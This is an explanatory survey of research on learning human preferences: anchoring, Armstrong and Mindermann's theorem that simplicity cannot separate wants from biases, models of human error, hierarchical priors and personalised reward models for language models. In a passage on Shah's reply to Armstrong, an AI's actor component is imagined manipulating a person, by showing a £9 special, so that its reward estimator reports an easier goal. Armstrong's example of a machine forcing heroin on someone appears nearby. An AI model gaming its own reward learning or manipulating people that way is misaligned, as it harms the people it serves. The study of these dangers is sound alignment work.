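People infer each other's preferences from very few choices, so their assumptions are one guide to a useful prior. Some of these inferences need only a simple form of utility. Jern and Kemp, in *Decision factors that support preference learning*, told 160 participants about two people who had each chosen a bag of sweets containing a certain brand, and asked which of the two liked that brand more. Their model gives each brand its own utility, with an independent normal prior, and adds up the utilities in each bag. It predicted the direction of people's answers in all eight comparisons, seven of which were statistically significant. For example, participants drew a stronger conclusion when someone had passed up one bag with three other brands than when they had passed up three bags with one other brand each. The model was less successful at predicting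 the size of such differences. Nothing in these stories suggested that one brand might change the value of another, so the experiment didn't test whether people would consider that possibility.

Bergen, Evans and Tenenbaum, in *Learning Structured Preferences*, tested exactly this with 480 participants. In one story, a man chooses three days on the beach and four on a cruise over four days on the beach and two on a cruise, and participants then choose between two new holidays for him. The researchers put the same kinds of numbers into stories about different goods and compared the answers with three utility functions for *A* units of one good and *B* of another:

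| Relationship | Utility function | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | α*A* + (1 − α)*B* | two brands of cherry soda |
| Complements | the smaller of α*A* and (1 − α)*B* | bicycle frames and wheels |
| Cobb–Douglas | *A*<sup>α</sup>*B*<sup>1−α</sup> | days on the beach and on a cruise |

Each function has a single unknown number, α, so we can learn a good deal about it from one choice. In all four stories about substitutes and three of the four about complements, the matching function correlated best with people's answers. But in two of the three Cobb–Douglas stories, the function for substitutes correlated better than the Cobb–Douglas function. People evidently recognised that a bicycle needs wheels and a frame in the right proportion, but there was no sign that they distinguished the subtler Cobb–Douglas pattern from substitutes.

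Simple rules, such as choosing the option with more of the preferred good or matching the ratio in the earlier choice, did about as well as the utility functions on many of the stories. The utility functions better captured how strongly people favoured an answer. Bergen and colleagues also gave the model the right function for each story and didn't explain how people know which one applies. Their results suggest that people rely on knowledge about what goods are for, which a general preference for short descriptions wouldn't supply.

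Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum compared priors over goals more directly in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009). Participants watched an animated figure move through a simple maze and judged which of several marked places it was heading for. One model assumed a single goal throughout, another allowed the goal to change, and a third allowed the figure to pass through an intermediate goal. The single-goal model handled changes of direction poorly, and the changing-goal model matched people's judgements best in the first two experiments. In a third experiment, designed around detours, the model with intermediate goals did best. The participants seem to have considered more complex goals when a simple one made the movement look inefficient, much as a mixture of spaces would shift weight toward complex goals.

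People's assumptions about others may still be simpler than the way people choose. In *Using Large-Scale Experiments and Machine Learning to Discover Theories of Human Decision-Making* (2021), Joshua Peterson and colleagues collected choices between gambles on about ten thousand problems and trained neural networks with different restrictions to predict them. Some networks had to value each gamble separately, while the most flexible one could value a gamble differently depending on the alternative. The most flexible network predicted best when trained on all the data, but more restricted theories did better with small amounts. The researchers pooled choices from thousands of people, so an assistant that learned this much context dependence from one person's choices alone would need far more data than that person could provide.

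David Bourgin and colleagues had already tried to reduce this need in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019). They first trained neural networks on artificial choices generated by psychologists' models of decision-making, then on small sets of real choices. On two standard collections of choices between gambles, these networks predicted better than any earlier method. The first stage acts as a soft prior because it starts the network close to a psychological theory, and the real choices can then move the network away from that theory where people don't follow it. The approach depends on having a reasonable theory, and psychologists have studied gambles far more closely than choices such as paying more for coffee on a Saturday.

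## Why simplicity alone cannot separate wants from mistakes

Suppose the café advertises a £9 special on its board only at weekends. The person again reports a maximum of £3 on weekdays and £5 at weekends. They may enjoy coffee more at weekends. Or coffee may be worth £3 to them all week, and reading the £9 price may raise their weekend answer. If they report two thirds of the coffee's real value plus one third of the price of the special, they say £5.

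Psychologists call this drift *anchoring*. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students to write the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, then state the most they would pay for several products. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered about $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered about $16.

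One Saturday without the special would show whether the day or the board changes the person's answer. Suppose the answer drops to £3. That shows the board affects their answers, but not whether it affects what they want. They might really enjoy a £5 coffee more when it seems cheap next to a £9 one. If so, buying a cup for £4.50 while the special is on the board leaves them 50p better off. If the board only anchors their answer, the same purchase leaves them £1.50 worse off.

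Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, makes the same point with an example about chocolate. Someone watches a film scene and then says what they would pay for a chocolate bar. In one version, a character spins a wheel that lands on either 1p or £100, and the viewer offers £1 after the low number and £3 after the high one. In the other, the scene reveals whether the bar contains nuts, and the viewer offers £1 without nuts and £3 with them. Most people would call the effect of the wheel a bias and the effect of the nuts a preference. But the behaviour looks the same, since in both versions one detail of the scene changes the offer by £2.

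*Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021) adds more explanations for a single pattern of behaviour. A buyer at an auction bids more for milk chocolate than for dark, and bids more after hearing a high number. They may like milk chocolate better and either be anchored by the number or enjoy naming prices close to numbers they have heard. Or they may like dark chocolate better but respond to the auctioneer's descriptions, because "sweet" sounds pleasant and "sour" doesn't. That response could be an error, or the description could change how much they enjoy the chocolate. Armstrong counts six combinations of preference and bias that lead to exactly the same bids.

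### Planners and reward functions

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem is general. They describe a person's behaviour as a *policy*, π, which gives the action the person takes in every state. A *planner*, *p*, is a function that turns a reward function into a policy. It covers all the person's skills, biases and mistakes, so it does the job of a choice model. A planner and a reward function *R* are compatible with the person's behaviour if

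$$p(R) = \pi$$

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows the whole policy, so it can predict everything the person will ever do. It still has to decide which compatible pair describes them. Armstrong, in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, lists several kinds of pair that always exist. For the coffee drinker, they include:

| Pair | What the person wants | How they choose |
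|---|---|---|
| Plausible | coffee, worth £3 at any hour | well, apart from drifting towards the price of the special |
| Fully rational | coffee, worth £3 normally and £5 when the special is on the board | always the best option |
| Fully anti-rational | the exact opposite of what the fully rational person wants | always the worst option |
| Indifferent | nothing at all | by a fixed routine that ignores what they want |

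In the formal version, the fully rational person gets a reward of 1 for whatever action their policy prescribes and 0 for any other.

Any reward function at all can be part of a compatible pair. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that ignores its input and always returns π. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no hypothesis about what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with David Hume's argument that statements about what is never imply a statement about what ought to be. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood of the behaviour under a reward function is

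$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

so a learner without a prior over planners, *P(p)*, has no likelihood and can't update its prior over reward functions.

Ng and Russell found a milder ambiguity. If a person always acts optimally, a learner that observes them in enough different environments can find their reward function except for its scale and an added constant, neither of which affects the best action. With an unknown planner, more environments don't help, because a planner that ignores the reward function can fit the behaviour in all of them.

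This ignorance can lead to high *regret*, the reward someone loses by not following the best policy. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues (2017): if any reward function is possible, then for every policy there is some reward function that makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible. Suppose a cup could be worth £1 more than its price or £1 less. A machine that always buys the cup risks a regret of £1, as does one that never buys it. Tossing a coin gives an average regret of 50p in either case, and no policy does better in the worst case.

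### How a simplicity prior treats the pairs

A simplicity prior is the usual way to get around no-free-lunch results, but Armstrong and Mindermann make the more surprising claim that it doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs an object.

Start with the simplest compatible pair, whatever it is. A short extra instruction applies its planner to its reward function and produces the policy. A few more instructions turn the policy into the indifferent pair, by wrapping it in a planner that ignores its input and adding a reward of zero everywhere. Similar instructions produce the fully rational pair and the anti-rational one. Armstrong and Mindermann call all three degenerate. If each conversion takes at most *c* bits, then

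$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \le K(\text{simplest compatible pair}) + c$$

where *K* is the complexity. The intended pair, the one that people would consider reasonable, can't be simpler than the degenerate pairs by more than *c* bits.

Reversing the signs is just as easy. Let −*p* be the planner that responds to any reward function as *p* would respond to its negative. Then −*p* applied to −*R* gives the same policy as *p* applied to *R*, and the complexities of these two pairs differ by at most *c* bits. Suppose someone likes coffee and is fairly good at getting it. We can describe the same behavior about as briefly by saying that they hate coffee and are fairly bad at avoiding it. A machine that acted on the second description would keep coffee away from a person who wants it.

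Armstrong and Mindermann prove both results for any programming language in which the conversions are short. They argue that reasonable languages meet this condition, but acknowledge that someone could design one in which the intended pair takes a single character. Pairs that are about equally simple can also differ greatly in probability, because under a simplicity prior a gap of ten bits makes one pair about 1,000 times as probable as the other. If the true pair had that advantage over its mirror image, a machine that averaged the two reward functions, weighted by probability, would choose the same actions as one that knew the truth. But the theorem doesn't establish which pair has the shorter description, so the machine could also be confident in the wrong one.

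The claim that the intended pair is clearly more complex than the degenerate ones is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann give three arguments for it. First, describing human biases takes a lot of detail. For example, the intended pair has to reflect that anchoring seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, people disagree about what is rational. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked about the Allais paradox in 1974, participants gave different answers, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Third, philosophers and scientists have long looked for a simple way to derive people's wants from their behaviour without finding one.

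An earlier draft of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) stated this step as a formal assumption, according to the paper's published peer reviews. One reviewer called the assumption strong and unjustified, but found the authors' later explanation convincing. The same reviewer thought the paper's no-free-lunch theorem added little to Everitt's and that the claim about simplicity was the main contribution.

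Other definitions of simplicity have similar loopholes. Penalising slow programs doesn't exclude the indifferent pair, because it runs about as fast as the policy. Limiting only the reward function's complexity favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero everywhere. Limiting only the planner's complexity favours the fully rational pair. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would still allow a combination that uses the indifferent pair in some situations and the fully rational pair in the rest.

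### The reply that Occam's razor may suffice

One critic accepts the theorems but rejects the arguments for the conjecture. The shortest program that produces a person's behaviour might work by computing what someone with their goals and their imperfect planning would do. In that case, the intended pair is the simplest compatible pair. The degenerate pairs are slightly more complex, because their programs must contain the intended pair to produce the policy.

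None of the three arguments rules out that the intended pair could be very complex and still be the simplest pair that produces equally complex behaviour. The critic adds that a similar argument would apply to physics. Given a complete history of the universe, we could construct degenerate combinations of laws and starting conditions that reproduce it, but few people would conclude that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature.

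Armstrong answers that the intended pair contains information the behaviour lacks, because we can work out from the pair which of a person's choices are mistakes. For example, paying more after seeing a wheel land on a high number is a mistake, but paying more for chocolate that tastes better isn't. The shortest program for the intended pair must therefore be long enough to generate both the behaviour and a list of the person's mistakes. For the degenerate pairs, the list is trivial, because the indifferent and fully rational people never make a mistake and every choice the anti-rational person makes is one. The intended pair can be as simple as these only if a short program can derive the list from the behaviour, and nobody has found such a program.

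The critic considers this argument circular, because the disputed hypothesis is that the shortest program for the behaviour already separates goals from planning. The objection seems logically sound. The failure to find a short derivation is some evidence that none exists, but the conjecture remains unproved.

The reversal of signs is harder to dismiss, because a machine that maximises −*R* instead of *R* does the opposite of what the person wants. The critic replies that we can add two cancelling negations to any theory, and Occam's razor works well enough elsewhere. But in physics, both versions of a theory predict the same events, so a physicist loses nothing by choosing the wrong one. The critic also doesn't believe simplicity is sufficient, and suspects that the simplest account of a human brain won't divide neatly into one planner and one reward function.

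Others doubt that the result matters in practice because they think a few natural assumptions would exclude the degenerate pairs. One commenter argues that the anti-rational pair can be discarded because he used a kitchen knife to make a sandwich when he could have stabbed himself. Armstrong agrees that one bit of information is enough to reject any particular pair, but he is concerned about all the pairs that remain, many of which are simpler than the intended one. He thinks a designer who had excluded them all would have specified the intended pair by hand.

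A comment on *Reward learning summary*, another article by Armstrong, proposes favouring planners that would succeed with many goals. The learner draws reward functions at random, with simpler ones more likely, and assigns higher prior probability to planners that would obtain more reward on average. The commenter calls this an evolutionary prior, because planners that usually do well are more likely to exist.

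Suppose a cup is equally likely to be worth £1 more than its price or £1 less. A rational planner gains 50p per offer on average, an indifferent one, which always buys, gains nothing, and an anti-rational one loses 50p. The proposal would therefore give little weight to the indifferent and anti-rational pairs. But the fully rational planner scores highest, so this prior would tend to treat anchoring as a taste for prices close to the number on the board. To avoid that, the designer would also have to give such tastes a low probability.

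### Priors over wants and errors together

In *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, Armstrong argues that a prior over preferences is of little use by itself, because almost all of the difficulty is in deciding how to update it. To do that, the learner needs what he calls a bridging law between behaviour and preferences. In assistance games, the usual law is that people know their reward function and follow it with some random error. Armstrong thinks this is false and could be dangerous. If a machine forced heroin on someone, they might ask for more, and under this law their requests would be evidence that they wanted it. People do have biases and an imperfect idea of what they want, but that description is too vague for a machine to use. The learner needs a joint prior, which gives a probability to each combination of wants and errors.

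A joint prior can permanently determine what the assistant does. Suppose the assistant considers only two explanations of the weekend price: a cup is worth £5 when the special is on the board, or it is worth £3 and the person is anchored. Both predict the same answers, so the odds between them never change. At even odds, the average value of a weekend cup is £4, and an assistant that acts on this average buys at £3.50. If the designer had made anchoring four times as probable as the £5 value, the average would be £3.40, and the assistant would never buy at £3.50.

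Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that the danger Armstrong described depends partly on how the machine is built. Suppose one component, the estimator, infers what the person wants by a fixed rule, and another, the actor, tries to maximise the reward the estimator reports. The estimator gives a probability of 30% to a maximum price of £6 and 70% to £4, and it applies the Boltzmann rule without taking the board into account. The actor predicts that anyone who has just seen a £9 special will accept a £5 cup, so it can manipulate the estimate to make the reward easier to obtain. If it puts the special on the board, the person accepts, and the estimator's probability for £6 rises to about 76%.

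In an assistance game, one system does both jobs, and the laws of probability prevent it from profiting in this way. The average of its possible posteriors, weighted by their probability, must equal its prior. If it knows that the person will accept whatever their maximum is, their acceptance gives it no information, and the probability stays at 30%. Shah acknowledges that a system with a wrong model of people would still learn the wrong preferences, though it wouldn't deliberately rig its own learning.

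Shah's reply addresses manipulation but not Armstrong's main problem, and Shah agrees that updating a distribution over reward functions raises many unsolved problems. Even a machine that can predict every human reaction needs a way to decide which reactions count. Armstrong compares heroin with strawberries. If someone dislikes strawberries but would love them after a few tries, most people would let a machine gently encourage that person to try some, but nobody would want it to force heroin on them. The person ends up wanting more in both cases, so the learner needs assumptions that distinguish the two.

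Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. They concern what counts as wanting something or choosing reasonably, and observation alone can't establish them. People constantly judge each other's preferences and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some of these assumptions.

A normative assumption can refer to how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice in the last round of a poker game. Bob can beat her hand only if he holds two particular cards, but he has been betting very confidently. She stays in. She may want his money and judge her chances from the cards, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and judge her chances from his confidence. The two reward functions are exact opposites, and both explain what she did. We could tell from her reasoning which one is right, provided we knew which parts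 of it referred to the cards and which to Bob.

For the chocolate buyer, Armstrong suggests assuming that a detail isn't part of what someone wants if it changes how much they will pay but their reasoning doesn't treat it as relevant. Under this assumption, the wheel's effect on the price is a bias, while the effect of the nuts reflects the buyer's taste. The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment who denied that the position of the stockings mattered would also count as biased. An assistant that sees only purchases can't apply this test because it has no access to the person's reasoning.

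### Models of particular mistakes

In practice, researchers usually list a few mistakes that people might make, then jointly infer what a person wants and which of these mistakes they make. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) covers false beliefs and *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward after a delay *d* counts for 1/(1 + *kd*) of its value. If *k* is 1 and *d* is in days, $110 tomorrow counts for $55, so the person prefers $100 now. But $110 in 31 days counts for $3.44 and $100 in 30 days for $3.23, so the same person would rather wait the extra day. Planners are called sophisticated if they foresee this change in their preferences and naive if they don't.

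Their learner is given the path a figure takes across a map to get lunch. A figure that heads for a vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop may be a naive planner that gave in to temptation. One that takes a longer route to the café may be a sophisticated planner avoiding the shop. The learner starts with independent uniform priors on the figure's utilities, beliefs, discounting and random error, and computes a joint posterior over them.

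In one test, the figure ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by the longer route. The learner assigned a probability of 0.59 to the hypothesis that the figure preferred the café. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred that the figure preferred doughnuts and attributed the café visit to chance. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% thought the figure preferred the café. The margin of error was seven points, so this could be an even split, but many of them clearly weren't just counting the visits. In another experiment, 120 people who had already seen evidence that the figure liked the café best rated temptation as the best explanation of a stop for doughnuts, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of the longer route.

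Evans and colleagues used people's judgements as the standard because they assumed that people are good at inferring preferences in familiar situations. Agreement with people is evidence that the learner shares their normative assumptions, but it can't show that those assumptions are correct. Evans and colleagues name alternatives to this standard as a priority for further work.

A known bias can even make learning easier. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example in which a rational person stays away from a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so a learner cannot tell from their behaviour which one is. An optimist takes the risk and goes for the larger reward. But the paper also found that a learner with the wrong model of a bias can infer rewards poorly.

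Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to avoid listing the biases in advance. They trained a neural network to imitate a person's planner, assuming that the person plans the same way in similar tasks. This isn't enough to identify the reward function, since a learner could still mistake someone who maximises *R* for someone who minimises −*R*. They therefore also assumed either that the learner knows what the person wants in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

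Shah and colleagues tested the method on simulated people moving around a grid, with biases such as naivety, overconfidence or short-sightedness. Learning the planner sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong bias, but the gain was far smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network that approximates one. They concluded that learners will need to combine data with knowledge of human biases for the foreseeable future. Better networks could reduce the loss from approximation, but not the need for assumptions that rule out −*R*.

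In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, De Peuter and Kaski built an assistant that infers a person's wants and biases while giving them advice. In one simulation, a person plans a day trip from a list of 100 sights, and the assistant doesn't know which topics interest them or how much they mind paying for admission. About half of the simulated people also had a kind of anchoring bias that made them refuse to add any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. When someone rejects a distant museum, the assistant has to consider that they may dislike museums or may be reluctant to change their route. Over 75 runs, inferring the bias led to significantly better trips after 11 interactions than assuming that everyone or nobody had it.

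In another simulation, people managed a stock of three products and might consistently overestimate or underestimate demand. Their average reward over 20 runs was as follows:

| Help | Average reward |
|---|---|
| None | 123.7 |
| A program watches ten decisions, infers the reward function and the bias, and takes over | 165.6 |
| The assistant gives advice throughout | 185.5 |
| A program that knows the true reward function takes over | 187.6 |

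The simulated people who received advice did almost as well as the program that knew what they wanted. They could also reject bad advice, so better inference alone doesn't explain the difference between advising and taking over. De Peuter and Kaski gave the assistant the same model of human error that they used to simulate the people. They didn't test what happens when this model is wrong, and they doubt that anyone could build a perfect one for real people.

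### Context effects without changing the utility function

The other options on a menu can also influence a choice. *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander, 2019) extends the multinomial logit so that each option's utility depends on which others are available. The model has a number for the effect of each option on every other option, so a menu of 20 drinks needs 380 numbers instead of 20. *DeepHalo* (2026) uses a neural network for the same purpose and can approximate any dependence on the menu if the options have no recorded features.

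These models can predict choices well without showing whether the menu changes what people want or only what they choose. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) shows how similar the two possibilities are mathematically. In its framework, utility depends on the option and on a hidden context, and the equations are the same whether that context is the person's income or an irrational influence on their decision.

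Some cognitive scientists instead keep the utility function fixed and explain context effects by people's limited ability to calculate. Andrew Howes and colleagues do this in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (2016). Suppose someone can't tell whether a latte or a mocha is better value, but can easily see that the mocha is better value than a second mocha on the menu, which is smaller and more expensive. If all six rankings of the three drinks were equally likely beforehand, three remain possible, and the first mocha beats the latte in two of them. The second mocha therefore makes it sensible to choose the first over the latte, even though the value of neither has changed.

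De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues apply a model of this kind to preference learning in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*. They say earlier work had to use simplified variants of the Bradley–Terry model because the more realistic models from cognitive science were too difficult to compute.

If limited calculation explains the effect, the learner needs only one utility for each drink and a few numbers describing how precisely the person judges them. This is a much smaller hypothesis space than one with 380 separate effects. This simplification depends on the normative assumption that the menu affects people's judgement and not their wants. That assumption would be wrong for Broome's Maurice, who feels cowardly at home only after turning down a mountaineering trip.

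Armstrong and Mindermann consider a more ambitious version, in which most biases are the best use of limited computation in the environments where people evolved. This approach could provide a prior over planners, but they think it would be extremely difficult to carry out and object that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

### When there may be no true price

All these methods assume that the person already has a preference for the learner to find. Many psychologists believe that people often construct a preference only when they have to choose or answer a question. In experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971), people often chose a bet with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the bet they had turned down. If coffee is similar, £3 and £5 are answers the person constructs in two different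 situations, and the person has no single real maximum.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* criticises standard choice models for ignoring the limits of human thinking and leaving out the meaning of the values that people apply when they decide. The paper suggests using those limits to guide models of human decisions and treating concepts such as fairness or kindness as inputs to a decision. To represent people who have no settled preference between two options, it suggests replacing a single utility with several numbers or a range. Armstrong writes in *Reward learning summary* that resolving the problems with our values is more like defining those values than discovering them.

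The best reply is that constructed preferences still have a stable part. In the study with social security numbers, the prices students offered rose with an arbitrary number, but nearly all offered more for the better of two similar products, such as a fine wine and an ordinary one. A learner can look for judgements that stay the same however someone asks the question. The coffee drinker would buy at £2.50 and refuse at £5.50 whether or not the special is on the board. The assistant can therefore treat their maximum as a range from £3 to £5 and be confident about any price outside it.

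Within the range, there may be nothing more to discover, and someone has to decide which price the assistant should follow. It could use the price the person gives when they see no other number, or the price they stand by after learning about anchoring. The two prices can differ, because someone who knows that the board influences them may still decide that a weekend coffee is worth £5.

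## Taking the prior from other people's preferences

A café chain with thousands of customers doesn't have to guess how likely a new one is to pay more at weekends, because it can look at how many of the others do. The usual way to do this is with a *hierarchical prior*, which has two levels. At the lower level, each person *i* has a maximum price θ<sub>i</sub>, and every figure they report is that maximum plus a random error. At the upper level, the maximum prices vary from person to person around an average. With normal distributions at both levels,

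$$\theta_i \sim N(\mu, \tau^2), \qquad y_{ij} \sim N(\theta_i, \sigma^2)$$

Here *y<sub>ij</sub>* is the *j*-th figure from person *i*, μ is the population average, τ measures how much people differ from each other, and σ measures how much one person's figures vary.

The chain estimates μ and τ from its existing customers. Suppose 400 of them each report four weekend figures, with a standard error of £1 per figure, and the average of all the figures is £4. The customers' averages differ partly because people differ and partly because the errors in four figures don't fully cancel. The errors account for a variance of 1/4. If the variance between customers' averages is 1.25, real differences between people account for the other 1, so τ is £1.

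A new customer is then one more draw from the same distribution. After *n* figures with an average of *ȳ*, the best estimate of their maximum is

$$\hat\theta = \mu + \frac{n}{n + \sigma^2/\tau^2}\,(\bar y - \mu)$$

Statisticians call this pull towards the population average *shrinkage*. For a customer whose figures average £6, it works out as follows:

| Figures reported | Estimate if τ is £1 | Estimate if τ is 50p |
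|---|---|---|
| 0 | £4.00 | £4.00 |
| 1 | £5.00 | £4.40 |
| 4 | £5.60 | £5.00 |
| 16 | £5.88 | £5.60 |

The pull weakens as the customer's own data grow. It is stronger in the right-hand column because a high figure is more likely to be an error in a population where people hardly differ.

The same method can help us decide how complex a hypothesis to take seriously. In an earlier example, the designer built each hour's price from a base, an adjustment for the day type and an adjustment for the hour, and chose how much each could vary. With a hierarchical prior, the customers' data determine those amounts. If hardly anyone's price depends on the hour once we know the day type, the estimated variation for hours will be close to zero, and the assistant will need a lot of evidence before it concludes that a new customer is an exception. If weekend adjustments vary widely, a few purchases will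 be enough for it to conclude that a new customer's adjustment differs from the average.

Population data can also show how preferences in different contexts are correlated. Suppose the most that customers will pay averages £3 on weekdays and £4 at weekends, both with a standard deviation of £1, and the correlation between the two across customers is 0.8. If a new customer will pay at most £5 on weekdays, their expected weekend maximum is £5.60, with a standard deviation of 60p, before they have bought anything at a weekend.

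However, data from more customers doesn't help separate wants from mistakes. If every branch advertises the £9 special at weekends and this anchors everyone, the population's weekend adjustment will include the anchoring effect. The assistant will then expect that effect in each new customer and treat it as a taste.

### From medical decisions to reward functions

Chajewska and Koller's *Utilities as Random Variables* (2000) applied this idea to decisions about prenatal testing. The tests carry a risk of miscarriage, so the right choice depends on how a woman values the possible outcomes. Each outcome combines the type of test, its accuracy, the health of the fetus, whether the pregnancy is lost and the chance of a later pregnancy. Excluding very unlikely combinations left 66 outcomes. Interviewers could cover about ten an hour, and people's answers became inconsistent as they tired.

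Chajewska and Koller proposed learning a distribution over utility functions from earlier patients. They assumed that the population consists of several groups, each with its own average and its own way of breaking utility down into parts. If **u** is the list of a patient's answers, **w** the unknown values of the parts, and *A* a matrix that converts the parts into utilities for whole outcomes, the best estimate for someone in a given group minimises

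$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert A\mathbf{w} - \mathbf{u}\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{2}(\mathbf{w} - \boldsymbol\mu)^{T}\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbf{w} - \boldsymbol\mu)$$

The first term measures how badly the estimate fits the patient's answers. The second measures the estimate's distance from the group average **μ**, and the matrix Σ describes how much the parts vary and how they vary together. For a single price reported several times, minimising this expression gives the shrinkage formula above.

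Their data came from interviews with 51 women, each covering 22 outcomes. The best models divided the women into three groups, and models that broke utility down differently for different groups scored higher than models that used the same breakdown for all of them. But Chajewska and Koller acknowledge that 51 people are too few to establish the structure. In their simulations with two groups, the method always found one very simple group and one fully general group when given 10 to 100 people, whatever the true structure was. With 1,000 to 5,000 people, it found the right structure or came very close. Learning how complex people's preferences are can therefore require data from far more people than learning an average.

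By then, marketing researchers had used hierarchical models on shopping records. In *The Value of Purchase History Data in Target Marketing* (1996), Peter Rossi, Robert McCulloch and Greg Allenby estimated how households differed in their responses to prices and brands, then calculated how much a seller would gain by setting each household's coupon individually. Compared with sending everyone the same coupon, using even one observed purchase per household made the gain in net revenue 50% larger, and using a short purchase history made it 2.5 times as large.

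*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) extended the approach to sequences of actions. Each demonstration has its own reward function, drawn from a distribution that the learner also estimates. On simulated random tasks, this hierarchical learner beat one that assumed a single reward function for all demonstrations. With more demonstrations, the hierarchical learner improved while the other slowly got worse, because it was averaging over more and more goals. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf generated the tasks from a hierarchical model, so the test shows what pooling information across demonstrations can achieve when its assumptions hold.

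These methods require a designer to choose a form for the population distribution, such as a normal distribution. Kelvin Xu and colleagues avoided this in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They used demonstrations of many related tasks to choose a neural network's starting parameters, so that a few training steps on a handful of demonstrations of a new task would produce a good reward function. The starting parameters serve as the population average. Taking only a few steps limits how far the network can move from them, much as a small τ does in the formula.

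### Describing each user by a few weights

Developers usually train a language model's reward model on everyone's comparisons together, which gives one reward function for all users. A separate reward model for each user would need thousands of comparisons from each of them. In 2025 several groups proposed a compromise, in which the reward for user *u* is a weighted sum of components that all users share:

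$$r_u(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{uk}\,\phi_k(x, y)$$

The function φ<sub>k</sub> scores answer *y* to prompt *x* on component *k*, and *w<sub>uk</sub>* is the weight this user puts on that score. The developer learns the components from many users, then estimates only the *K* weights for a new user.

For the coffee chain, a component would be a curve with a value for each of the 168 hours. One curve might be flat, another high only at weekends, and a third high only in the early morning. Describing each customer would take three numbers instead of 168. Thousands of customers contribute to the curves, so the curves can be as complicated as the population's data support, and only the differences between customers have to be simple.

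Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, found little benefit in using more than about six components when they had 40 answers from each user. Between 10 and 20 answers were enough to estimate a new user's weights. Their method always asks the question whose answer is hardest to predict from what it has learned so far, and 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. After only five answers, the personalised model predicted a user's choices better than a single model shared by all users. A separate model for each user needed about 25 times as much data to do equally well.

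However, language models simulated most of these users. In one dataset, each simulated user had two of fourteen traits, such as liking long answers or informal ones, so a few weights were bound to describe them well. Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the method on 28 volunteers, who each made 15 comparisons and then preferred the personalised answers to GPT-4o's ordinary ones 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This is encouraging, but the study didn't include answers adapted to the average volunteer, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from adapting to the differences between volunteers.

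*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) also describes a person by weights on learned features, which all users share. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) instead gives each user a small adjustment to the reward model's parameters and builds all the adjustments from one shared matrix.

The most striking result for real users is unreliable. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) used PRISM, a collection of conversations in which 1,500 people from 75 countries compared answers from language models. It set the number of components, from 2 to 50, by testing on held-out data. For new users with about four examples each, it reported an accuracy of 71%, against 61% for one shared model. But *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) found a bug in the released code. The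 code stored the chosen answer as ordinary text and the rejected one as a list with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the chosen answer from the punctuation. When Eldagla and colleagues fixed the formatting and ran the code, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the general reward model they had started from. They report that correspondence with the *LoRe* team traced the inflated figures to this bug.

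A successor by Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, is closer to a full hierarchical prior. It represents each user by a distribution instead of a single set of weights, and this distribution narrows as the user makes more comparisons. During training, a penalty keeps users close to a set of clusters learned from the whole population. Lee and colleagues compared it with one shared model and with their own run of the *LoRe* method. For new users, the accuracies were:

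| Data | One shared model | *LoRe* method | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM (simulated users with very diverse tastes) | 90.5% | 88.6% | 95.1% |
| TL;DR (annotators comparing summaries) | 60.4% | 61.0% | 62.4% |
| PRISM | 60.2% | 59.7% | 61.6% |

The gain is large for simulated users, whose preferences really are weighted sums of ten reward models, but it is only one or two percentage points for real people. On PRISM, the population prior seems to account for nearly all of the gain. When Lee and colleagues replaced the learned clusters with a standard normal distribution, accuracy for new users fell to 60.3%, about the same as the shared model's.

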